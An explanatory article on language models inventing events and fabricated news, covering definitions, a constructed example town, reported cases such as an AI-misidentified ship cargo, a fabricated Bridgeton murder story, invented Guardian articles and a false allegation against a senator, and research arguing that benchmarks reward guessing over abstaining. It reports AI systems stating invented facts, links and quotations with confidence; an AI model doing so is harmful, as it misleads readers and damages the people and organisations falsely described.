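# Invented Events and Fabricated News Written by Language Models

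## What does it mean for a language model to invent an event?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It produces answers, summaries and news articles by making that prediction repeatedly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Language models are known to invent events, which means they describe something that did not happen, usually fluently and often with many names and numbers.

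Models also invent books, studies and people. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) gives two examples from consecutive weeks. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued a report, apparently produced with help from OpenAI's tools, that cited studies that do not exist, and the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books they never wrote. A real book or study should appear in a catalogue, but there is often no comparable place to look up an event in a small town, which causes much of the difficulty with invented events.

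### How a language model writes

The text that a user or another program gives the model is the prompt. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. It picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. For a prompt p and a reply of n tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

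P(x₁, …, xₙ | p) = P(x₁ | p) · P(x₂ | p, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | p, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how likely a piece of text is to follow the text before it. True statements often get high probabilities because the training text contains many of them, but the formula doesn't require a probable sentence to be true. After the words "The mayor of the town," a personal name is very likely to come next, even if the training text never mentioned that mayor.

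The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the program over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the statements in this text as true or false, so the program is trained only on examples of fluent language. Later stages train it to follow instructions and, with mixed success, to abstain, meaning to reply that it does not know or that it finds no sign of the thing in question.

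A language model's training data contains no text written after a certain date, called its training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in late 2025 has no reports in its training data about a town's housing market in 2026, but it will still continue a prompt about that market.

Many products fill part of this gap with web search. When a user asks a question, the software around the model fetches pages and adds their text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists confusing a model's training objective with the deployed system as a common error, and recommends naming the tools around a model when describing what it can do. This is good advice when discussing invented events, because the same model can behave differently with and without search. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on made-up terms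 and names, and noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots abstain, probably because the search found nothing.

A reader can't tell from the prose whether a search took place. The model generates text the same way, and in the same even tone, whether it draws on its weights alone or on fetched pages. When the OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one colleague's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. A program that had consulted a library record would have returned one title. Links in an answer are weak evidence of a search. For J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, a journalism professor logged 839 chatbot responses, and many of the links in them were dead or incomplete. Few users check, and *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for research on AI errors, describes people who assume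 such output works "like a traditional information source".

### Hallucination, misinformation, disinformation

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact when no one asked for a falsehood. Misinformation is false content that circulates as true, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is false content that a person makes or spreads knowing it is false and wanting others to believe it.

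These terms can overlap, since hallucination describes how a statement arose and misinformation describes what happened to it afterwards. A strike that a chatbot made up for one user is a hallucination, and it also becomes misinformation once that user repeats it to the neighbours as news. Disinformation requires a person with a purpose, and people disagree about how far that separates it from a model's error.

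Researchers define hallucination differently. OpenAI's definition covers plausible but false statements. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes content that external evidence does not support. This wider definition suits invented events better because it covers unsupported claims that nobody has proved false. The survey also distinguishes hallucination from creativity, which is deliberate, while neither the designer nor the user normally intends a hallucination. By that distinction, neither a short story about a housing shortage nor fake news that somebody requested is a hallucination, although the fake news may contain exactly the same sentences as a hallucinated report.

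### Routes to an invented event

The following example is a construction for illustration. Dunmarrow is a made-up town of 40,000 people. Suppose that it has a council, a weekly newspaper and an ordinary housing market, and that no housing crisis took place there in 2026. Each of these prompts could still end in an account of one:

- "What is new in Dunmarrow?"
- "What caused Dunmarrow's 2026 housing crisis?"
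- "Write a news report on the Dunmarrow housing crisis."

If a user asks "What is new in Dunmarrow?" and a model answers with a crisis, the model has added the crisis unprompted. Something similar happened in the J-Source experiment. Google's Gemini generated a report that school bus drivers in Québec had called a strike for September 12, 2025, and attributed it to a news outlet that does not exist. The outlet's web address meant "fictional example" in French.

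The question "What caused Dunmarrow's 2026 housing crisis?" contains a false premise, meaning that it takes something untrue for granted. A model can reject the premise or supply causes. Jung and Gonen built thousands of such questions by recombining parts of the names of real events. They asked several small, freely downloadable models where one of these inventions, the "Delta Air train crash", had happened. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B said the crash was not widely known, then described a collision of a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen 3 8B replied that no well-documented event of that name appeared to exist, but then mentioned a train derailment near Atlanta that had briefly grounded a Delta plane. A model can therefore reject the event in the question and still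 add another. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which models had abstained, and 11 of them contained a false or made-up statement about something else.

Suppose a user asks a language model to "write a news report on the Dunmarrow housing crisis", and there was no such crisis. If the model complies, it produces a fabricated report, which is a text in the form of news or an official report whose central event is invented. A user who knows there was no crisis gets what they asked for. But a resident who has heard a rumour could type the same words in good faith, so the prompt alone does not show what the user knew.

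Any of these prompts can lead to the same result if someone publishes a false post about Dunmarrow's crisis and the model finds it in a search and repeats it. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a test in which a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon cited as true. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality, which is correctness about the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. A model that accurately summarises a false page is faithful to its input but factually wrong, so whether it has hallucinated depends on which standard is used.

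It is hard to tell from a finished article how a model came to invent an event, because the article does not show the prompt. Searches of the web, news and research papers found no real case of a model inventing a housing crisis. The nearest parallel is a murder story carried by NewsBreak, which a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database describes as the most downloaded news app in the United States. The story described a killing at Christmas 2023 in Bridgeton, New Jersey. Local police announced that "nothing even similar to this story occurred", as Al-Sibai reported in *Police Say AI-Generated Article About Local Murder Is “Entirely” Made Up* for the magazine Futurism. Readers could not have worked out from the text whether a model had added the murder unasked, followed a false premise, been told to invent it or copied another page.

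### What a reply contains

The following reply to the question about causes is also a constructed example. The letters mark the claims that someone could check.

> Dunmarrow's housing crisis began in March 2026 (a), when the closure of the Kestrel Lane flats (b) left 1,140 households (c) without a permanent home. Rents rose 38 percent in six months (d). On April 14 (e) the council's housing director, Ines Hallorby (f), told a public meeting: "We have run out of rooms, not just houses" (g).

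| Mark | Claim | Kind | Record that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The crisis began in March 2026 | Date | Local newspaper for that month |
| b | The Kestrel Lane flats closed | Named place | Map, property register |
| c | 1,140 households lost their homes | Figure | Council's count of homeless households |
| d | Rents rose 38 percent | Figure | Published rent statistics |
| e | A public meeting took place on April 14 | Date | Council calendar |
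| f | Ines Hallorby is housing director | Named official | Council staff list |
| g | Hallorby spoke these words | Quotation | Minutes or a recording |

Some of these claims depend on others. If the council employs no one named Ines Hallorby, the quotation attributed to her is false too. A staff list is especially useful here because it is complete, so a missing name proves that the person doesn't work there. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, needed only its own records to establish that five quoted experts did not exist. Josh Richman named them in a post on Techdirt's *Hallucinations* page. A site called News-USA Today had quoted all five as EFF experts within two months.

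The claim that Dunmarrow had a housing crisis at all carries no letter. No single office keeps a list of crises.

### An invented event and a wrong detail

Alansari and Luqman separate two kinds of factual error. A factual contradiction is a wrong answer about something real, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A factual fabrication describes something that does not exist; their example is a model that answers a question about the first person on Mars with "Sarah Collins in 2022". Cossio also lists incorrect facts separately from fabricated entities, but the formal definition he takes from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, does not make this distinction. It represents the model as a function h and the truth as a function f, and defines a hallucination as any input s for which h(s) ≠ f(s). Under this definition, a wrong date for a real flood and a flood that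 never happened are the same kind of mismatch, although they are quite different for someone who has to correct the record.

Suppose Dunmarrow really had suffered a crisis in which 410 households lost their homes. The figure of 1,140 would then be a wrong detail, which an editor could replace with the council's count, and the rest of the report could stand. In the example, though, there was no crisis. If the council publishes its ordinary count of homeless households, a reader may conclude that the model got the figure wrong but that the crisis was real. Correcting individual details leaves the central claim in place, and usually the only evidence against that claim is the absence of any record of the event.

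The lack of a record is stronger evidence against an event the more likely a real one was to leave a record. Let r be the chance that the search would have found a trace of the event if it had happened. An empty search multiplies the odds that it happened by 1 − r. Starting from even odds, the probability falls to about 1 percent if r is 0.99, but only to 33 percent if r is 0.5. For a murder in Bridgeton, r is close to 1, since the police would have known of it, and they could deny it flatly. For a housing crisis, r is much lower, because a crisis has no agreed threshold, it may build up over months, and a small newspaper may never have used the word. The calculation also assumes that there are no pages about an event that never happened, which stops being true once someone publishes a false one.

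Jung and Gonen ran into the same limit on a large scale. They could not prove that their made-up names referred to nothing, so they counted a name as non-existent if it had no exact match, under four ways of capitalising it, in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. That search was far more thorough than any a reader would make, but a web search on a sample of the names still flagged 4.6 percent as existing. The collection also ended in 2023, so it did not cover anything newer, and many questions about events concern the most recent months.

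Some invented events are easier to refute. General knowledge is enough to rule out the story of Sarah Collins on Mars. The Québec bus strike was also easier to refute than most, because school transport really had been disrupted that day. Operators had withdrawn electric buses made by the company Lion over a technical fault. The strike could be called either an invented event or a wrong cause for a real one. The real disruption made the story easier to believe, but it also meant that a checker could point to a documented cause other than a strike. There is no such documented cause to check against for the imaginary crisis in Dunmarrow.

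## Which events have models invented without being asked to, and what followed?

### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to board the ship and called off the operation only when officials discovered that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN made the episode public that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

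Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters of the US military's commando forces, queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military.

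Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes part of CNN's article, in which two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and another source said military planes were in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked into the basis of the report and learned of the chatbot. The ship continued its voyage. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as "merely a misuse of resources" because the error was discovered in time, but one of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

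This account relies entirely on four people whom CNN did not name. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its requests for comment. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, also did not immediately respond, according to the agency report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

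The severity of the chatbot's mistake is hard to judge without knowing what the ship was carrying. If the cargo was industrial pumps that could also be used in a nuclear plant, the chatbot guessed badly about something ambiguous, but if it was furniture, the chatbot made the components up. The wording of the query also matters, and Schuler and The Maritime Executive describe it only in general terms. The chatbot introduced the idea of a nuclear program unprompted if the analyst only asked what the manifest entries meant, but the analyst suggested the answer if the question was whether they could be weapons parts.

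The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. An analyst can treat a chatbot's answer as a lead. Once the same claim was in the usual report format, commanders had no obvious reason to handle it differently from any other report, and officials learned that AI had played a part only after investigating. The Pentagon's AI principles already require military systems to be traceable and personnel to exercise judgment over their use. But CNN found that commands and agencies use different systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Its sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, which would make the ship an unusually serious example of a known problem.

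The case falls between a wrong detail and an invented event. The ship and its voyage were real, and an editor could in principle have corrected just the cargo. But the cargo was the only reason for the report, so correcting it would have left nothing to report.

### A murder in Bridgeton

In December 2023, an AI-generated news story was published about a murder in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that never happened. Its headline announced a "Christmas Day Tragedy" and linked it to growing gun violence in small towns, according to *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction*, the Standard's reprint of a 2024 Reuters investigation. Fox 29's *AI-generated story about deadly Christmas shooting is fake, South Jersey police warn* quotes the article's opening reference to "the joyous celebrations of Christmas Day". The radio station New Jersey 101.5 reported that the story described a "local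 resident" dying of multiple gunshot wounds in a home on West Broad Street and said the Cumberland County Prosecutor's Office was investigating. Both the street and the office exist.

Reuters dates the article to Christmas Eve. If that is right, NewsBreak described the murder in the past tense a day before it was supposed to have happened. Anyone who compared the two dates could have rejected the story without calling the police.

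The story spread on social media, and someone alerted the Bridgeton police, who denied it on Facebook on December 27. NewsBreak told Reuters that it removed the article the next day. The police statement, which Boing Boing's *AI generated article hallucinates Christmas Day murder in small New Jersey town* (2024) quotes at length, includes a note from the foot of the NewsBreak article. According to the note, AI had assisted with the content, which might contain errors, and readers should verify critical information with trusted sources. The NewsBreak article named no author. Boing Boing looked for its text in two public web archives and found no copy in either.

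Accounts conflict about where the story came from. According to New Jersey 101.5, the article credited an outlet called New Jersey Insight. NewsBreak blamed "the content source" and gave Reuters a link to a website, findplace.xyz, whose operators did not reply. Dan Kennedy, who writes about the news media, concluded that the report originated at NewsBreak and that AI had apparently written all of it. Nobody has published the prompt. Judging by the headline, someone may have asked for a general article on gun violence in small towns and the model added a killing as an example, but that is a guess. There is no sign that a person wanted a false murder story, whereas a man in China deliberately used ChatGPT that spring to produce false reports of a train crash in Gansu.

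Kennedy describes a second NewsBreak story. Through human error, the Mid Hudson News in Newburgh, New York, published a false report of violence. NewsBreak picked it up and added an AI-written commentary that blamed social media for contributing to the violence, which had not occurred.

The murder story seems to have caused some alarm in Bridgeton and taken up some police time. NewsBreak says it has more than 50 million monthly users, but it is not known how many of them saw the story. Other errors on the app had more measurable effects. Food to Power, a food bank in Colorado, told Reuters that it had to turn people away on three occasions in early 2024 because NewsBreak had given the wrong times for food distributions. Harvest912, a charity in Erie, Pennsylvania, complained to NewsBreak about two stories announcing a 24-hour foot-care clinic for homeless people, warning that homeless people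 would walk there and find no clinic. NewsBreak removed the articles about both charities and said they were based on incorrect information on some of the charities' own web pages. If so, the errors began before any model was involved.

Reuters counted at least 40 instances since 2021 in which NewsBreak's use of AI tools had affected the communities it serves. The count also includes stories under made-up bylines and material taken from competitors, so it doesn't measure how often the app invented events. In March 2024 NewsBreak added a warning to its homepage that its content "may not always be error-free". People had already shared the murder story even though it carried a more explicit warning.

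### A missile story in a news summary

The prompt behind the Bridgeton story is lost, but the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, published the full outputs of a smaller case from 2023. Its *Hallucination In Summarization* describes an attempt to have ChatGPT summarise an American evening news broadcast that led with the Chinese balloon then drifting over the United States.

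The researchers gave ChatGPT the text of the broadcast in pieces, and it revised its summary with each prompt. The early summaries described the balloon correctly. At the third prompt, ChatGPT wrote a new story in which the United States accused China of testing a hypersonic missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. It added that China had shot down a US weather balloon the week before. The broadcast didn't mention a missile, the balloon was Chinese, and nobody had yet shot it down.

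The researchers then repeated the whole sequence five times. The table shows what happened to the balloon story in the third summary of each of the six runs.

| Run | Third summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | China tests a hypersonic missile and has shot down a US balloon |
| 2 | The balloon belongs to China's Beidou satellite navigation system |
| 3 | The balloon is a satellite that can launch weapons against communication systems |
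| 4 | Nothing invented, but the balloon is missing altogether |
| 5 | A Chinese hypersonic missile test has raised tensions |
| 6 | China has launched a missile to destroy one of its own satellites |

Five of the six runs contained invented material, and the sixth left out the main story of the evening. Six runs on one broadcast are too few for a reliable rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval for five out of six is wide, from about 36 percent to more than 99 percent. The researchers had seen no such problem with the same story a month earlier, and they could not tell whether OpenAI had since changed the model or the earlier result had been luck. OpenAI has replaced that 2023 version of ChatGPT several times, so the figure doesn't apply to current products.

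Some of the invented stories resembled real events. The first used the British spellings "defences" and "destabilising", although the broadcast was American, and the GDELT Project noticed that its details resembled coverage of a Chinese test in the Guardian and the Financial Times in 2021, before the model's training cutoff. The story in the sixth run resembled an event from 2007, when China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The model was probably continuing a text about China, the Pentagon and an object in the sky with material that had followed similar words in its training data. If so, at least some of these stories were old news presented as that evening's. Someone who looked up "China hypersonic missile test" would have found real articles and might have taken them as confirmation.

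The error did no known damage because the researchers checked the summary against the broadcast. People usually ask for a summary to avoid going through the original, and a user who had not seen the broadcast would have had nothing to check it against. The summary also presented true and false stories in the same style, and a user who checked the true ones first would have found them accurate.

### Articles, experts and links

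In April 2023 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported that ChatGPT had been inventing Guardian articles. A researcher had found a reference to an article supposedly written by a named Guardian reporter a few years earlier, but could not find the article itself. According to MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*, the newspaper searched extensively and asked the reporter before it concluded that the article had never existed. The researcher had asked ChatGPT about articles on a particular subject, and it "had simply made some up", Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, says in InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by “The Guardian*. ChatGPT supplied only the reference and did not write the article itself.

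The reporter's memory did not settle whether the article had existed. Moran wrote that its existence "seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it". The model had matched a plausible subject with a reporter who might well have covered it, and a journalist with years of published work cannot remember every article. The newspaper's archive was better evidence, but an article can also be missing from an archive because it was removed, and a missing article looks like proof to someone who already suspects a cover-up. Futurism's *Newspaper alarmed ChatGPT references article never published* quotes Moran's concern that invented references could feed conspiracy theories about the "mysterious removal" of articles on sensitive subjects.

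The episode directly affected the Guardian by taking up staff time, and the newspaper set up a working group on AI. In a similar episode from the same period, ChatGPT invented a dispute between Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the podcaster Lex Fridman. It told a journalist at Insider that Crawford was one of Fridman's leading critics, and it supplied links and citations. This episode ended even sooner, because the journalist contacted Crawford, who said that all of the links and citations were fabricated.

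In 2026, News-USA Today printed quotations from five Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) experts who did not exist. Readers can discover that a reference is invented by searching for the article, but they have no particular reason to look up a quoted speaker. The five could be identified as invented from EFF's staff records, but not what someone had asked a model to write, or whether an editor had read the articles before they appeared. The articles harmed EFF by attributing opinions to it that no one there had expressed, and they harmed readers, who believed they were getting an expert's view. When the campaign website of Philadelphia's sheriff listed news stories that local outlets could not find in their archives, those outlets could at least say so, and the campaign had to answer for the list.

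Gemma, a family of small Google models that anyone can download, invented an allegation against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, and news coverage of it. Blackburn described the incident in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on October 30, 2025. Someone had asked Gemma whether she had ever been accused of rape. No such accusation exists, but Gemma wrote that a state trooper had made allegations against her during her 1987 state senate campaign, and it gave links to news articles as support. Blackburn replied that her campaign was in 1998, that there was no such trooper, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

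The question did not assume there had been an accusation, and it could have been answered with "no." But it did introduce the subject, so the case is less clearly unprompted than GDELT's missile. Anyone could check that the year was wrong, but the allegation itself was harder to disprove. Blackburn had to rely on her denial and on the fact that the links did not lead to a supporting source.

Google replied publicly that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions. It removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through other channels. A Google executive had already told Blackburn at a Senate hearing that hallucinations were a known problem the company was working to reduce. Blackburn rejected that description and called Gemma's answer defamation.

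Google's defence is somewhat persuasive, since a small model without web search is a poor source on a living person's history. But the website did not stop people from asking such questions, and Gemma gave its false answer in the same form as it would a documented one. The number of people who saw the false answer before Blackburn published it is unknown. Her letter and the news reports about it probably showed the answer to far more people, along with the denial.

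### What the cases have in common

The false claims appeared in formats that readers had learned to trust. The Bridgeton story ran in an app that also carries licensed articles from Reuters, the Associated Press and CNN. The claim about the ship came as an intelligence report, and the allegation against Blackburn came with links. An intelligence report used to be fair evidence that an analyst had examined the sources, and a link used to be fair evidence that a page existed. A language model can write a report without examining any sources and can make up a link to a page that doesn't exist, so both are now much weaker evidence. People who have relied on these formats for years may be slow to adjust.

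Specific details probably discouraged checking too, because a street name or a reporter's byline suggests that someone looked up the facts. The Guardian case offers some support for this, since the newspaper searched at length for an article that fitted its reporter so well. But these cases provide no measurement of how details affect readers. The details also helped to refute the claims, because the police knew West Broad Street and Blackburn knew the year of her campaign.

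In the most harmful cases, nobody checked the claim before using the text. Commanders began preparing to board a ship because of a report whose basis they had not examined. NewsBreak published a story about a murder that a call to the Bridgeton police would have ruled out, and News-USA Today could have checked its story with EFF's press office. The researcher who looked for the Guardian article and the journalist who contacted Crawford did check, and little was lost in their cases except time. Checking was easy in nearly every case. The ship may be the exception, since a misreading of classified intelligence is harder to verify from outside, but even there officials found the error once they looked.

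These cases came to light because the invented events involved people or organizations that kept records and had a reason to object. Bridgeton has a police department, the Guardian has an archive, and a senator can write to the head of Google and expect an answer. If a model told one resident of Dunmarrow about an invented housing crisis, the council might never hear of it. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often models invent events, and they probably overrepresent events that are easy to refute.

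## Why does a model write confidently about something that did not happen?

Research on the causes of invented events relies mainly on mathematics and controlled experiments. The best-known explanation comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual tests of models then reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* is based on their September 2025 paper, and a revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

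### From judging statements to writing them

The argument starts with a simpler task than writing, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. The paper divides all plausible texts on a subject into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, receives one text at a time and has to label it valid or not. Half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from E.

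Any language model can do this task. One computes the probability that the model gives to the text and labels the text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then links the model's performance as a classifier to its performance as a writer:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of texts it mislabels. The last term, δ, compares how often the model generates texts above the threshold with how often such texts occur in the source of the training data.

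The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. If a false text lies above the threshold, it adds only 1/(2|E|) to the mislabelling rate, because errors make up half the test and are all equally likely. But the model generates that text with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. The other failure is a true text below the threshold. When δ is small, the model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in reality. Few of those it generates can be true, because errors far outnumber valid texts, so the rest must be false.

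Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If a model mislabels 15 percent of birthday statements and δ is 0.02, its error rate when writing birthdays is at least 2 × 0.15 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 28 percent.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its fit to the training text. This agreement between probabilities and frequencies is a form of calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its output would look nothing like the training text, and δ would be very large.

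### Facts that appear only once

A model that has seen enough English can recognise a misspelling it has never seen before, because spelling follows patterns. No pattern predicts the date of a council vote, so a model can only get it right if the date appeared in its training data, and a single mention may not be enough.

The theory measures this with the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If six of ten news reports cover the same flood and the other four each cover a different event, the singleton rate is 4/10, or 40 percent. The idea comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear only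 once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed.

For a training set of N examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, and on the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. OpenAI gives the example that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of them wrong. Capitals of countries appear so often that the bound sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues mention town meeting notes as a likely source of singletons.

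To apply the formula to local events, suppose that 100 million training examples give dates of such events and that 30 million of those dates appear nowhere else. With 364 wrong dates per question and δ at 0.02, the lower bound is 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0.02 = 0.26, so the model gets at least 26 percent of such dates wrong. But if the data consist of 10,000 examples about a single town, the term containing N grows from 0.015 to 0.90, so the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. The theorem applies to large classes of facts, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for Dunmarrow.

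It also rests on strong assumptions. The training data contain no errors, and users ask the same mix of questions as the data contain. Every question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. The authors concede that the assumption about users' questions is unrealistic, but they expect models to make even more errors when the mix differs or the training data contain mistakes. The result also needs a small δ, which is reasonable right after pretraining but not necessarily later. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

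The assumption that each question has one correct answer is the hardest to apply to invented events. If someone asks what caused a crisis that never happened, the only correct response is to reject the premise, so the singleton bound is better suited to questions like the date of a real council vote. The Is-It-Valid inequality is more general and covers questions about invented events, but it gives no number until someone measures the mislabelling rate.

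Invented references don't fit the singleton account well either. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most publications appear in several places, yet models have often made up books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This probably applies to the Guardian articles that ChatGPT made up.

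### Tests of the theory, and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction directly by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records containing actors, titles, directors and years. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false output rose from roughly 0 to 50 percent. That is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but calibration also got worse, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

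The same pattern appeared in four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, trained on made-up biographies. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination in the smallest model, T5-Small, by about 40 percent. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so it generated them more often and produced fewer uncertain statements. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 percent. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots, so its results are probably the better guide. These experiments support the direction of the effect quite well, but they used small models and uniform biographies, which are very different from news.

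OpenAI rejects the objection that the theory makes hallucination inevitable, on the grounds that a model can abstain. The 2025 paper describes a program that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it never writes anything new either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, and proved that giving up calibration would not prevent hallucination in a model that produces statements absent from its training data. With high probability, some of those statements would be false, and more training data alone would not solve the problem. However, their framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it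 writes a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain.

The earlier theory also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that if that were so, discovery would be practically impossible. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and tested them on results from after their training cutoffs. Models whose training data held more one-off facts made more correct discoveries. In their version of the theory, discoveries and hallucinations come from the same pool of plausible guesses. If each guess has an even chance of being true, the model produces one hallucination for every discovery.

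This objection is sound, and it holds for local news too, because a rent rise is a better guess about an unfamiliar town than a meteor strike. But a plausible guess is less useful in news than in chemistry. A chemist can test a proposed formula and discard it, while a reader who asks what happened in Dunmarrow wants a record of real events and may have no way to check the reply. General knowledge of towns is also not enough to work out which one closed its flats in March.

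### Tests that reward guessing

Later training has only partly taught models to abstain when they are unsure, and Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being correct scores higher on average than "I don't know". Even a birthday picked at random scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

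Such a test also rewards confident, specific answers. A model that replies "sometime in autumn" gets no credit when the correct answer is September 30, so it has a better chance of scoring if it names a day. The training text probably adds to this, since news reports mostly state dates and figures without hedging.

The 2025 paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

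The proposed alternative is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, an error costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.) A model whose answer has a 40 percent chance of being right can expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, and should abstain. At 90 percent it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and should answer. Under ordinary scoring both answers would have been worth giving, for 0.4 and 0.9 points.

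The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive to maximise accuracy.

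In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The researchers scored the results first by plain accuracy, then with instructions that gave half credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, without → with safeguard |
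|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

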